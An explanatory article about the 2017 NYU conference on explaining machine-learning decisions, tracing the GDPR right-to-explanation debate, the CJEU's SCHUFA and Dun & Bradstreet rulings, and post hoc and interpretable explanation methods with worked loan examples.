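# Algorithms and Explanations: the 2017 NYU conference on explaining machine-learning decisions

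## What the 2017 conference was and what it asked

"Algorithms and Explanations" was a two-day conference at New York University (NYU) School of Law on 27 and 28 April 2017. Lawyers, computer scientists, social scientists and practitioners discussed when people affected by a machine's decision should get an explanation of it. Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at NYU, organised the conference for the law school's Information Law Institute, with support from Microsoft. The European Union had adopted its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a year earlier and would begin to apply it in May 2018. Legal scholars were already arguing over whether it gave people a right to such explanations.

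### The Institute and its earlier conferences

According to its *About Us* page, the Information Law Institute studies the law, policy and social norms that affect the flow of information in a digitally networked society, and it welcomes researchers from any discipline. According to its *People* page, faculty director Strandburg was a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory before her legal career, and former director Helen Nissenbaum has a doctorate in philosophy.

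The Institute held its first conference on algorithms, Governing Algorithms, on 16 and 17 May 2013, together with NYU's department of media, culture and communication. Commentators were describing algorithms as powerful entities that control everything from financial trades to the news, and the organisers began by asking what exactly algorithms "govern". Platformed's listing for the event, *Governing Algorithms* (2013), already included secrecy and inscrutability among the themes. Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz questioned whether "the algorithm" is a coherent thing to study in *Governing Algorithms* (2013), a "provocation piece" for the conference. The main speakers wrote responses to the piece, and other scholars then replied to them.

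Musiani (2013), in an article that partly recalls the event, similarly complained that people share a broad definition of an algorithm as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output, and take much of the rest for granted. Moritz Hardt, then a researcher at IBM, wrote in *Occupy algorithms* (2013) that the participants came from more than a dozen fields, a breadth he found "quite new and challenging".

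One session in 2013 came close to the theme of the 2017 conference. The law professor Frank Pasquale spoke about consumer credit scoring, financial modelling and high-frequency trading, and challenged advocates of algorithmic finance to justify aspects of its use. Hardt replied with a talk on how computer scientists might account for fairness when designing algorithms, and Strandburg moderated, according to NYU School of Law's *Multi-disciplinary "Governing Algorithms" conference held at NYU Law*.

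The Institute's next conference on the subject, Algorithms and Accountability, took place on 28 February 2015. It was more practical, covering legal, policy and ethical problems in media, commerce and education. The speakers included Julie Brill, then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference* (2015) lists transparency, fairness and equal treatment as the main concerns. Pasquale, Strandburg and Nissenbaum took part in all three conferences. By 2017 the discussion had moved from what algorithms are, to the harms they might do, to explanation as a remedy.

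### The argument behind the question

That remedy was explanation. The abstract of the programme, NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Explanations* (2017), begins with a traditional view of accountability, which holds that powerful actors will make fewer errors, abuse their power less and act less arbitrarily if they have to explain the basis of their decisions.

The organisers did not explain how this happens, but a refused loan illustrates it. An applicant who learns that the bank counted three missed payments can correct the error by showing that two of them belong to someone else with the same name. A loan officer who has to write down a reason cannot easily refuse someone because of a grudge. Once the reasons are on file, an auditor can check whether the bank treated two similar applicants alike. This way of thinking comes especially naturally to lawyers. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable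 Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls explanation their "primary tradecraft": judges write opinions, and administrators respond to public comments.

Machine learning complicates the traditional view because it may produce good decisions that people cannot explain. The organisers granted that data-driven methods promise more accurate and efficient decisions, but wrote that the rationale behind each decision "remains opaque to human understanding". If both claims are right, a society may have to choose between getting the most accurate decisions and getting reasons for them.

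The organisers therefore asked when, and to what extent, law or ethics should oblige decision-makers to provide "humanly meaningful explanations of individual decisions". They left open who should receive these explanations, mentioning both the people affected and society at large, whose needs may differ. Someone refused a loan wants to know what went wrong in their case and perhaps what to do about it, whereas a regulator may care more about how the lender treats whole groups of applicants. The abstract also rests on the technical premise that machine-learning decisions are opaque, which part of the programme was meant to examine.

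### The nine panels

The table gives the speakers with the institution and, where the programme states it, the field.

| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| 1. Reasons for giving reasons, in law and ethics | Kevin Stack (Vanderbilt, law); Katherine Strandburg (NYU, law); Andrew Selbst (Yale and Georgetown, law) |
| 2. Automated decision-making and the obstacles to explanation | Duncan Watts (Microsoft Research); Jenna Burrell (UC Berkeley, information); Solon Barocas (Microsoft Research) |
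| 3. Methods of explanation in machine learning and their trade-offs | Foster Provost (NYU, business); Krishna Gummadi (Max Planck Institute for Software Systems); Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon, computer science and engineering); Enrico Bertini (NYU, engineering); Alexandra Chouldechova (Carnegie Mellon, public policy and statistics); Zachary Lipton (UC San Diego, computer science) |
| 4. Regulation | Sandra Wachter (Oxford Internet Institute); Deven Desai (Georgia Tech, law and ethics); Alison Howard (Microsoft) |
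| 5. Health | Francesca Rossi (IBM Watson Lab); Rich Caruana (Cornell, computer science); Federico Cabitza (Milano-Bicocca, human-computer interaction) |
| 6. Consumer credit | Dan Raviv (Lendbuzz, a lender); Aaron Rieke (Upturn, a policy group); Frank Pasquale (Maryland, law) |
| 7. Media | Gilad Lotan (BuzzFeed); Nicholas Diakopoulos (Maryland, journalism); Brad Greenberg (Yale, Information Society Project) |
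| 8. The courts | Julius Adebayo (Fast Forward Labs); Paul Rifelj (Wisconsin public defenders); Andrea Roth (UC Berkeley, law) |
| 9. Policing and surveillance | Jeremy Heffner (HunchLab, predictive-policing software); Dean Esserman (Police Foundation); Kiel Brennan-Marquez (NYU, law) |

The panel on methods had about two and a half hours, while each of the others had an hour or an hour and a quarter. The five panels on particular fields included people who built these systems or worked with them. A lender shared a panel with Pasquale, the author of *The Black Box Society*, and a public defender shared one with an academic lawyer. Education, one of the three fields in 2015, had no panel this time, and neither did employment.

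Microsoft was a sponsor, and the programme also lists three of the thirty panel speakers under Microsoft or its research arm. Ira Rubinstein, who moderated the panel on regulation, had spent 17 years in the company's law department before joining NYU. These ties are relevant to anyone reading that panel, though they don't show that the company influenced what anyone said.

In a May 2017 account of the conference for the blog Approximately Correct, Lipton, one of the speakers on methods, considered whether humans can explain their own decisions. The question matters to the organisers' argument because calling a machine opaque implies a comparison with someone who is not. If a loan officer's stated reasons are often made up afterwards, the machine is being compared with a weaker standard than the abstract suggests. Selbst and Barocas quote a related finding from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman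 that people who overrule a formula because they think they know more about the case "are wrong more often than not". That finding is about accuracy, though. An officer's stated reason can still be useful even if it doesn't describe how the officer decided, because the applicant can contest it and a court can hold the bank to it.

The discussions survive mostly on video. The programme page links to recordings of an evening discussion with Jer Thorp of the Office for Creative Research and of every panel except the one on policing. The 2013 conference left its written papers online as well, but the 2017 conference seems to have no published proceedings, and NYU School of Law mentions none in its list of the Institute's events.

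Some of the conference's influence is visible in later publications. In the first footnote of their article, Selbst and Barocas thank the conference's participants, along with those of seven other conferences and workshops between February 2017 and January 2018. They also thank seven people by name who spoke or moderated at NYU, among them Strandburg, Wachter and Pasquale. The footnote is good evidence that they tried out their argument there, but it doesn't show which parts of the article changed as a result. Because they thank eight audiences, no single one can be given much credit for the changes.

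### What a machine-learning model is

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into a prediction, and it differs from other rules in where it comes from. Suppose a lender starts each applicant at 300 points, adds 4 for every thousand dollars of income, subtracts 50 for every missed payment, and approves anyone who reaches 400. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and one missed payment scores 300 + 160 − 50 = 410 and gets a loan. With a second missed payment, the score would be 360, and the lender would refuse.

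This model's features, or inputs, are income and missed payments. If the lender's staff chose the numbers 4 and 50 from experience, they wrote the rule by hand. In machine learning, a program uses the records of thousands of past loans to find the numbers that best predict who repaid. The program can also find subtle relationships that no staff member would have noticed, which is a large part of the method's appeal but also where the difficulty of explaining its decisions begins.

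The lending rule above is easy to follow, and Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that help to explain why:

- It is linear: each missed payment costs 50 points, whether it is the first or the tenth.
- It is monotonic: more income always raises the score. In a model without this property the score might rise with income up to $60,000, fall for a while and then rise again.
- It is continuous: a small change in income makes a small change in the score, with no sudden jumps.
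- It has low dimensionality, meaning few features. A person can draw a graph of a model with two or three variables, but nobody can picture one with five hundred.

A model that lacks these properties can become what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutable, with rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their minimum test for understanding a model, taken from Lipton, is whether a person can work out in their head what it will do with a given input.

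Under the GDPR, an automated decision is one about a person that an organisation makes by technical means without meaningful human involvement. If the lender's computer refuses everyone below 400 points and nobody looks at the file, the refusal is an automated decision. When a judge reads a defendant's risk score before passing sentence, the score is a prediction and the judge makes the decision, at least if the judge gives the matter real thought. The organisers wrote more broadly of "decisionmaking processes" that use machine learning, which covers both situations.

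### Three sources of opacity

People who call such a system opaque may be complaining about different things. Burrell, who spoke on the second panel, had distinguished three kinds of opacity the year before in her paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and working of the model itself.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to explanation. A credit-scoring company may keep its formula as a trade secret, or withhold details for fear that applicants will game the score. Selbst and Barocas note that in some cases consumers do not even know a score exists, because the company that produces it deals only with other businesses.

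Lack of technical knowledge remains a problem even without secrecy. If the company publishes its source code, an applicant who cannot program learns nothing from it. Desai, who spoke on the regulation panel, and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that there are fundamental limits to what anyone, even a trained programmer, can learn from software with the full source code. New York City's legislators met this difficulty soon after the conference. A 2017 draft bill centred on disclosing source code, but the version they adopted set up a task force to look at other approaches.

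Even an expert with full access to a model may be unable to understand it because of its scale and how it works. A program that learns to recognise cats in photographs finds its own features in the images, and people may have no words for some of them. Selbst and Barocas think this problem is less common in areas such as credit, where experts usually choose the features by hand (length of employment, for example). Models in those areas are more likely to be hard to understand because of the number of features and the ways they interact.

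The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A legislator can address secrecy by requiring disclosure, and an applicant who lacks technical knowledge can consult an expert, but neither step simplifies a very complex model. Selbst and Barocas, who adapted Burrell's scheme, note that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems that have little to do with machine learning, since a bank manager could always refuse a loan without saying why. They also add a category, the nonintuitive model, whose rules a person can follow without seeing why they should hold. Their example, from the law professor Paul Ohm, is a marketer who can tell from the fruit people eat for breakfast which shoes to advertise to them.

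The computer scientist Ed Felten, who had spoken at the Institute's 2015 conference, made similar distinctions a month after the 2017 conference in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017). He separated four complaints, including that nobody can explain how an algorithm is consistent with law or ethics. Felten suspected that explainability may not be a problem peculiar to algorithms, and that the same commonsense principles should apply to any system. Selbst and Barocas disagree, because they think inscrutable and nonintuitive rules set machine learning apart. But they are closer to Felten than this suggests, since they concede that people have long complained about "byzantine" rules and claim that machine learning can produce rules far more complex than those of the most elaborate bureaucracy.

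## Whether EU law gives a right to an explanation

No article of the GDPR explicitly grants a right to an explanation. In 2016 and 2017 scholars disagreed about whether several of its provisions together create one, and two of those who argued about it in print, Wachter and Selbst, spoke at the NYU conference. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of the dispute by holding that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of how the organisation reached it.

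### The provisions in dispute

The argument was about three parts of the GDPR:

- Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
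- Articles 13 to 15 deal with information. An organisation that makes such decisions must say so and must give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this unprompted, around the time it obtains the data. Article 15 lets the person ask for it at any time.
- Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital does not bind anyone by itself.

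The only passage that mentions an explanation is therefore not binding, and the scholars had to argue about what the binding passages imply.

### Three readings from 2016 and 2017

Two Oxford researchers, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), started the debate when they wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the law would "effectively create" such a right. They relied on the phrase about meaningful information, and thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's features relate to its predictions. An applicant could then learn which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

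Goodman and Flaxman's best argument for explanations is that people need ones they can understand to see how discrimination arises in a given model. A lender can delete race from its data, but postcodes may carry much of the same information, and deleting everything that correlates with race may make the model useless. Goodman and Flaxman also expected companies to take the new law seriously, because it would apply directly in every member state and allow fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

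Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), answered that people were conflating different kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers how a system works in general. The lender in the earlier example might tell all applicants that it scores them on income and missed payments and refuses those with low scores. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers one case. The lender might tell an applicant that they scored 360, which was 40 points too few, and that two missed payments had lowered their score by 100 points.

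Wachter and colleagues also distinguished explanations by timing. Before a decision (*ex ante*), the lender can normally explain only the system, since there is no decision yet. Afterwards (*ex post*), it can explain either the system or the decision. They allowed an exception for simple models that an organisation discloses in full, because an applicant could then work out the result in advance.

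In public debate, the right was mostly described as a right to have a specific decision explained after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in each provision and did not find it. Article 22 does not include an explanation among its safeguards, and the CJEU had held in an earlier case that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule. The omission also looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting the safeguard of an explanation in the binding article, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text put it there.

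Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 do not give people a right to an explanation of a decision, because an organisation has to provide the information before it makes one. A person can use Article 15 after a decision, but it uses the same words as the other two articles, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. Most member states had also limited a similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection directive to general information about the system. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that the GDPR gave people only a "right to be informed", though they accepted that courts might one day read a right to an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

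Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought that both earlier papers had neglected the most important word, "meaningful". Goodman and Flaxman had relied first on Recital 71 and then on Articles 13 and 14, without working out how the right would operate. Wachter and colleagues had concentrated on timing and the type of explanation. Selbst and Powles proposed a functional test, under which information is meaningful if the person can do something with it. At a minimum, it must let them use their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, someone refused a loan should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. The information must also make sense to someone without technical training.

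They preferred this test to one based on the value of explanations for personal autonomy, which they also considered important. Autonomy is hard to measure, and they feared that a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets would outweigh such a vague interest.

Selbst and Powles also argued against the distinction between a system and its decisions. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. Anyone who knows the lender's whole rule and the applicant's data can calculate the score. A complete explanation of the system therefore explains every decision, and the lender can run the calculation before it announces a result.

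This argument is strongest when the organisation discloses everything. But most explanations are summaries, and a summary of the system can tell people very little about their own case. Selbst and Powles recognised that a list of the features that matter most on average may explain nothing about an unusual applicant. They answered that such a list would not satisfy the law because it would not be meaningful to that applicant. The distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew is therefore real in practice, but it doesn't settle how much information the GDPR requires.

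Europe's data protection authorities partly supported each side in draft guidelines of October 2017, which Selbst and Powles quote. The authorities wrote that Article 15 implies general oversight rather than "a right to an explanation of a particular decision". But they added that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis it was made.

The researchers disagreed less about substance than the titles of their papers suggest. Wachter and colleagues described their right to be informed as a limited right to an explanation of how systems work. Selbst and Powles still objected strongly to the title of the Wachter paper, because they expected the first company sued under these provisions to cite it in its defence.

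### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

Before the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain, it had to decide who must give one. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely consumers are to repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

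The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* of 7 December 2023 rejected that defence. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant information about the logic behind the score, because it had made no decision. The bank might have to give that information but could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. An industry could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two companies.

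This ruling removed some of the limits that Wachter and colleagues had expected. They had warned that any right to an explanation would cover few decisions, and that Article 22 might be read either as a prohibition or merely as a right to object. The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, and that it can cover credit agencies. The Court did not settle what an explanation must contain. Its list of minimum safeguards for automated decisions authorised by national law included human intervention and the chance to express a view and challenge the decision. The list omitted the explanation that Recital 71 mentions alongside them, which fits what Wachter and colleagues had said about Article 22.

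### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a €10 phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to heise's *ECJ* report, the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria. The refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, points out.

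CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which told the company to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company said it had used certain socio-demographic data about her and weighted them equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient because CK could not tell from it how the company had arrived at her score, according to extracts from the judgment on the legal site datenrecht.ch. The court required the company to provide the information or at least give adequate reasons why it could not. CK then tried to have the ruling enforced, and the court handling enforcement asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

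The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" gives the person a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company *actually applied* to their data to reach a particular result. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

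The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding it. This is essentially the functional test of Selbst and Powles. The Court also compared the language versions of the GDPR, whose words for "meaningful" differ slightly, and read them as complementary. Selbst and Powles had made a similar comparison of the German, French and Dutch texts.

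Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy the Court, because a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who receives it. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse (paragraph 61 of the judgment, in datenrecht.ch's extracts), so a lender with an inscrutable model must still find a way to explain what it did. Selbst and Powles had already written that if a technology cannot meet the legal requirement, organisations must change it or stop using it for such decisions.

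The Court suggested that a company could explain a credit profile by telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the lending example, the applicant would learn that one missed payment instead of two would have raised the score from 360 to 410, enough for a loan. This is a counterfactual explanation. The Court wrote only that it "could in particular be appropriate", although the consumer law commentary presents it as something a company must provide. Another form may be equally suitable if the person can understand it.

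The judgment contradicts the central claim of Wachter and colleagues, that Article 15 covers only how a system works in general. Their argument from the drafting history also matters much less, since the right comes from Article 15 and does not depend on what the legislators left out of Article 22. They were correct that Recital 71 could not create the right alone, but the Court could still use the purpose of Article 22 to interpret Article 15. Goodman and Flaxman were right about the result, though Selbst and Powles made the better legal argument for it. It is still uncertain whether a person can insist on the exact weight of each feature, which Wachter and colleagues had included in their definition of a specific explanation.

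A company that considers the requested information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had a general rule against access that would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Wachter and colleagues had predicted that trade secrets could heavily curtail people's rights, whereas Selbst and Powles saw no reason to assume this under a new law. The Court came closer to Selbst and Powles, but it did not give people direct access to everything. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised companies to prepare a simple explanation of the process and the data, in the hope that they would then not have to disclose technical details.

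On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

### The law in December 2026

The right that the Court recognised applies when no human is meaningfully involved in a decision, so organisations have a reason to claim that one was. Uber did so when four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts over suspected fraud. For three of them, a Dutch court found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome (Turki 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. In a related case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023 ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to give drivers meaningful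 information about certain automated systems.

Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. The first is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask a lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation if its assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. They can also express their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR's because applicants do not have to show that the computer decided alone, but it applies only to consumer credit.

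The second is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

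It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the obligations. A company could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until the postponed obligations take effect.

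Meanwhile, the European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, is meant to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. One amendment concerns the exception in Article 22 for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a person can argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have made the decision equally well. Turki writes that under the proposal, this argument would no longer be enough by itself.

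Another amendment would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive. For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to four past workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers, to examine their likely effects. In Turki's account of their study, employers could more easily resist a request by arguing that the worker was really collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The institute represents one side of such disputes, and its study is a forecast of how courts would apply a text that is not yet final, but the concern is plausible. A request like CK's, made to understand and contest an automated decision, serves the purpose the CJEU gave the right of access and should be hard to call abusive. A driver who wants the same information for a claim about pay would be in a weaker position.

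The member states settled their position on the data part of the package on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) summed it up on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* as more protection for trade secrets, weaker data protection and easier use of personal data to train AI. In November the European Parliament was still discussing the package. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a common text before the law changes, so for now the GDPR applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

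The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, which gives British organisations more freedom to automate decisions than those in the EU. The safeguards include giving people information about the decisions taken about them and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

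## How a machine-learning decision can be explained

A lender that must explain a decision to an applicant can use a model simple enough for people to read, or it can use a complicated model and run a separate method afterwards to explain each decision. Researchers call the second approach post hoc explanation. Speakers at the NYU conference had worked on both approaches, and one had published a critique of both.

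### A model that doctors could read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s medical project behind the standard argument for readable models. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations, were the most accurate models. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

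Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would have denied them the care that was saving them. The researchers knew how to correct the neural network for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. It might have made the same mistake about pregnant women, for example. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method.

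Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, to see whether a readable model could be as accurate as an opaque one. They used a *generalised additive model*, which predicts a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that the program fits to the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The curve can bend, whereas in logistic regression it must be a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and drew them as heat maps. They tested the same methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

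The table gives the accuracy of each method as an AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died (or was readmitted) than to a random patient who survived (or was not readmitted). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
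| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Making the model readable barely reduced its performance on these tasks. The comparison does not include a neural network. The one from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it slightly ahead of the additive model. The result also comes from medical records, where each feature already means something to a doctor, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work for photographs.

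The new model also scored asthma patients as low risk, but this time anyone could see it on the graph. A doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Caruana and colleagues found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Correcting the model still requires someone who knows enough medicine to find the asthma graph suspicious.

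### Several explanations of one refusal

Post hoc methods are easiest to compare on a rule small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a lender calculates

score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

and approves anyone who reaches 8. An applicant with an income of €30,000, one missed payment and two years at the same address scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, and the lender refuses.

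The oldest of the three methods comes from Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014). Provost spoke on the methods panel. They wanted to explain why a program had classified a web page as, for example, adult content that advertisers would want to avoid. Such a program's features are words, often tens of thousands of them, so a list of all their weights would be useless. Martens and Provost look for a minimal set of words whose removal from the page would change the classification. In one example, the set includes "welcome", "fiction", "erotic" and "enter". A second test used news stories, and the explanations were again short and specific to each document.

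In the loan example, this method would pick out the missed payment. The applicant would score 8 without it, whereas removing the two years at the address would only lower the score. Deletion suits words, which are either in a text or not, but it is less clear what deleting an income would mean.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), published a few months after the conference, presents a more general method. It can change features as well as remove them, and it produces counterfactual explanations, the form that the CJEU later suggested for credit decisions. Any one of three simple changes would have brought the applicant's score to 8: an income of €45,000, no missed payment, or five years at the address.

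To choose among the possibilities, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered applicant x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part grows as the model's score for x′ gets further from y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from x. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time to give the first part more weight, until the score for x′ is close enough to y′. It doesn't need to describe the model's inner workings.

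The explanation depends on how the distance d is defined, because euros and years are not directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 in income, one missed payment and one year at an address. The three changes then have distances of 1.5, 1 and 3, and the closest counterfactual is the one without the missed payment. If time at an address typically varied by four years, the third distance would be 0.75, and the lender would tell the applicant about their time at their address instead.

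Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they measured distance without adjusting for the features' different scales, some counterfactuals described impossible students, including one with a grade average of −1.6. Adjusting for scale fixed the grades. The test also exposed a bias, since the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. But they warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

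Anupam Datta, also on the methods panel, had worked on measuring how much each feature matters. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), replace one feature with a random value from the population and see what happens. The influence of feature i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where Q is whatever the investigator wants to know about, X is the real data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with feature i drawn at random. Q can be one person's result or the share of women a company hires. Their example is a moving company whose model uses both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, so a simple comparison cannot tell which one the model relies on. If randomising gender changes nothing and randomising lifting ability raises the share of women hired, the model is using lifting ability.

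An input's influence on a single decision is the chance that replacing it with a random value changes the result. Suppose that, in the lender's population, zero and one missed payment are equally likely, as are two and four years at an address. Half of applicants earn €30,000, a quarter €40,000 and a quarter €50,000. Redrawing the missed payments gets the applicant approved half the time. Redrawing income gets the applicant approved a quarter of the time, when the new income is €50,000. Redrawing the years at the address never leads to approval, because even four years gives a score of only 7.

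The years can affect the score, although they seem not to here. An applicant with €40,000 and four years scores 9, while one with €40,000 and two years scores 7. In real data, too, features often seem not to matter when they are tested one at a time. When Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in an income dataset, they found that for more than half of them no feature on its own influenced the result.

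Their solution is to redraw sets of features and divide the credit among them with the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members. In the loan example, the method redraws the three features one after another, in all six possible orders, and records how much each adds to the chance of approval. Redrawing the years first adds nothing, but redrawing them after income raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.375. If the features vary independently, the averages over all six orders are 0.42 for the missed payment, 0.23 for income and 0.04 for the years. They add up to 0.69, the chance that the lender approves someone with three random features.

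Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only measure that meets three reasonable conditions: features with the same effect get the same credit, the credits add up to the total, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets less credit.

The applicant could now receive any of these explanations:

| Method | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Removing evidence | The missed payment |
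| Counterfactuals | €15,000 too little income, one missed payment too many, or three years too few at the address |
| Influence, one feature at a time | Missed payment 0.5, income 0.25, years 0 |
| Influence with the Shapley value | Missed payment 0.42, income 0.23, years 0.04 |

Every row is correct, and the model is very simple. The methods differ because they answer different questions, so a law that requires only "an explanation" lets a lender choose among them.

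### Lipton's objections

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers were promising interpretability without defining it. They wanted it for trust, for discovering causes and for checking fairness, among other things, and a method that serves one purpose may not serve another. A model could be transparent in at least three senses: a person might be able to work through the whole model, understand each part separately, or prove that training will reach a unique solution.

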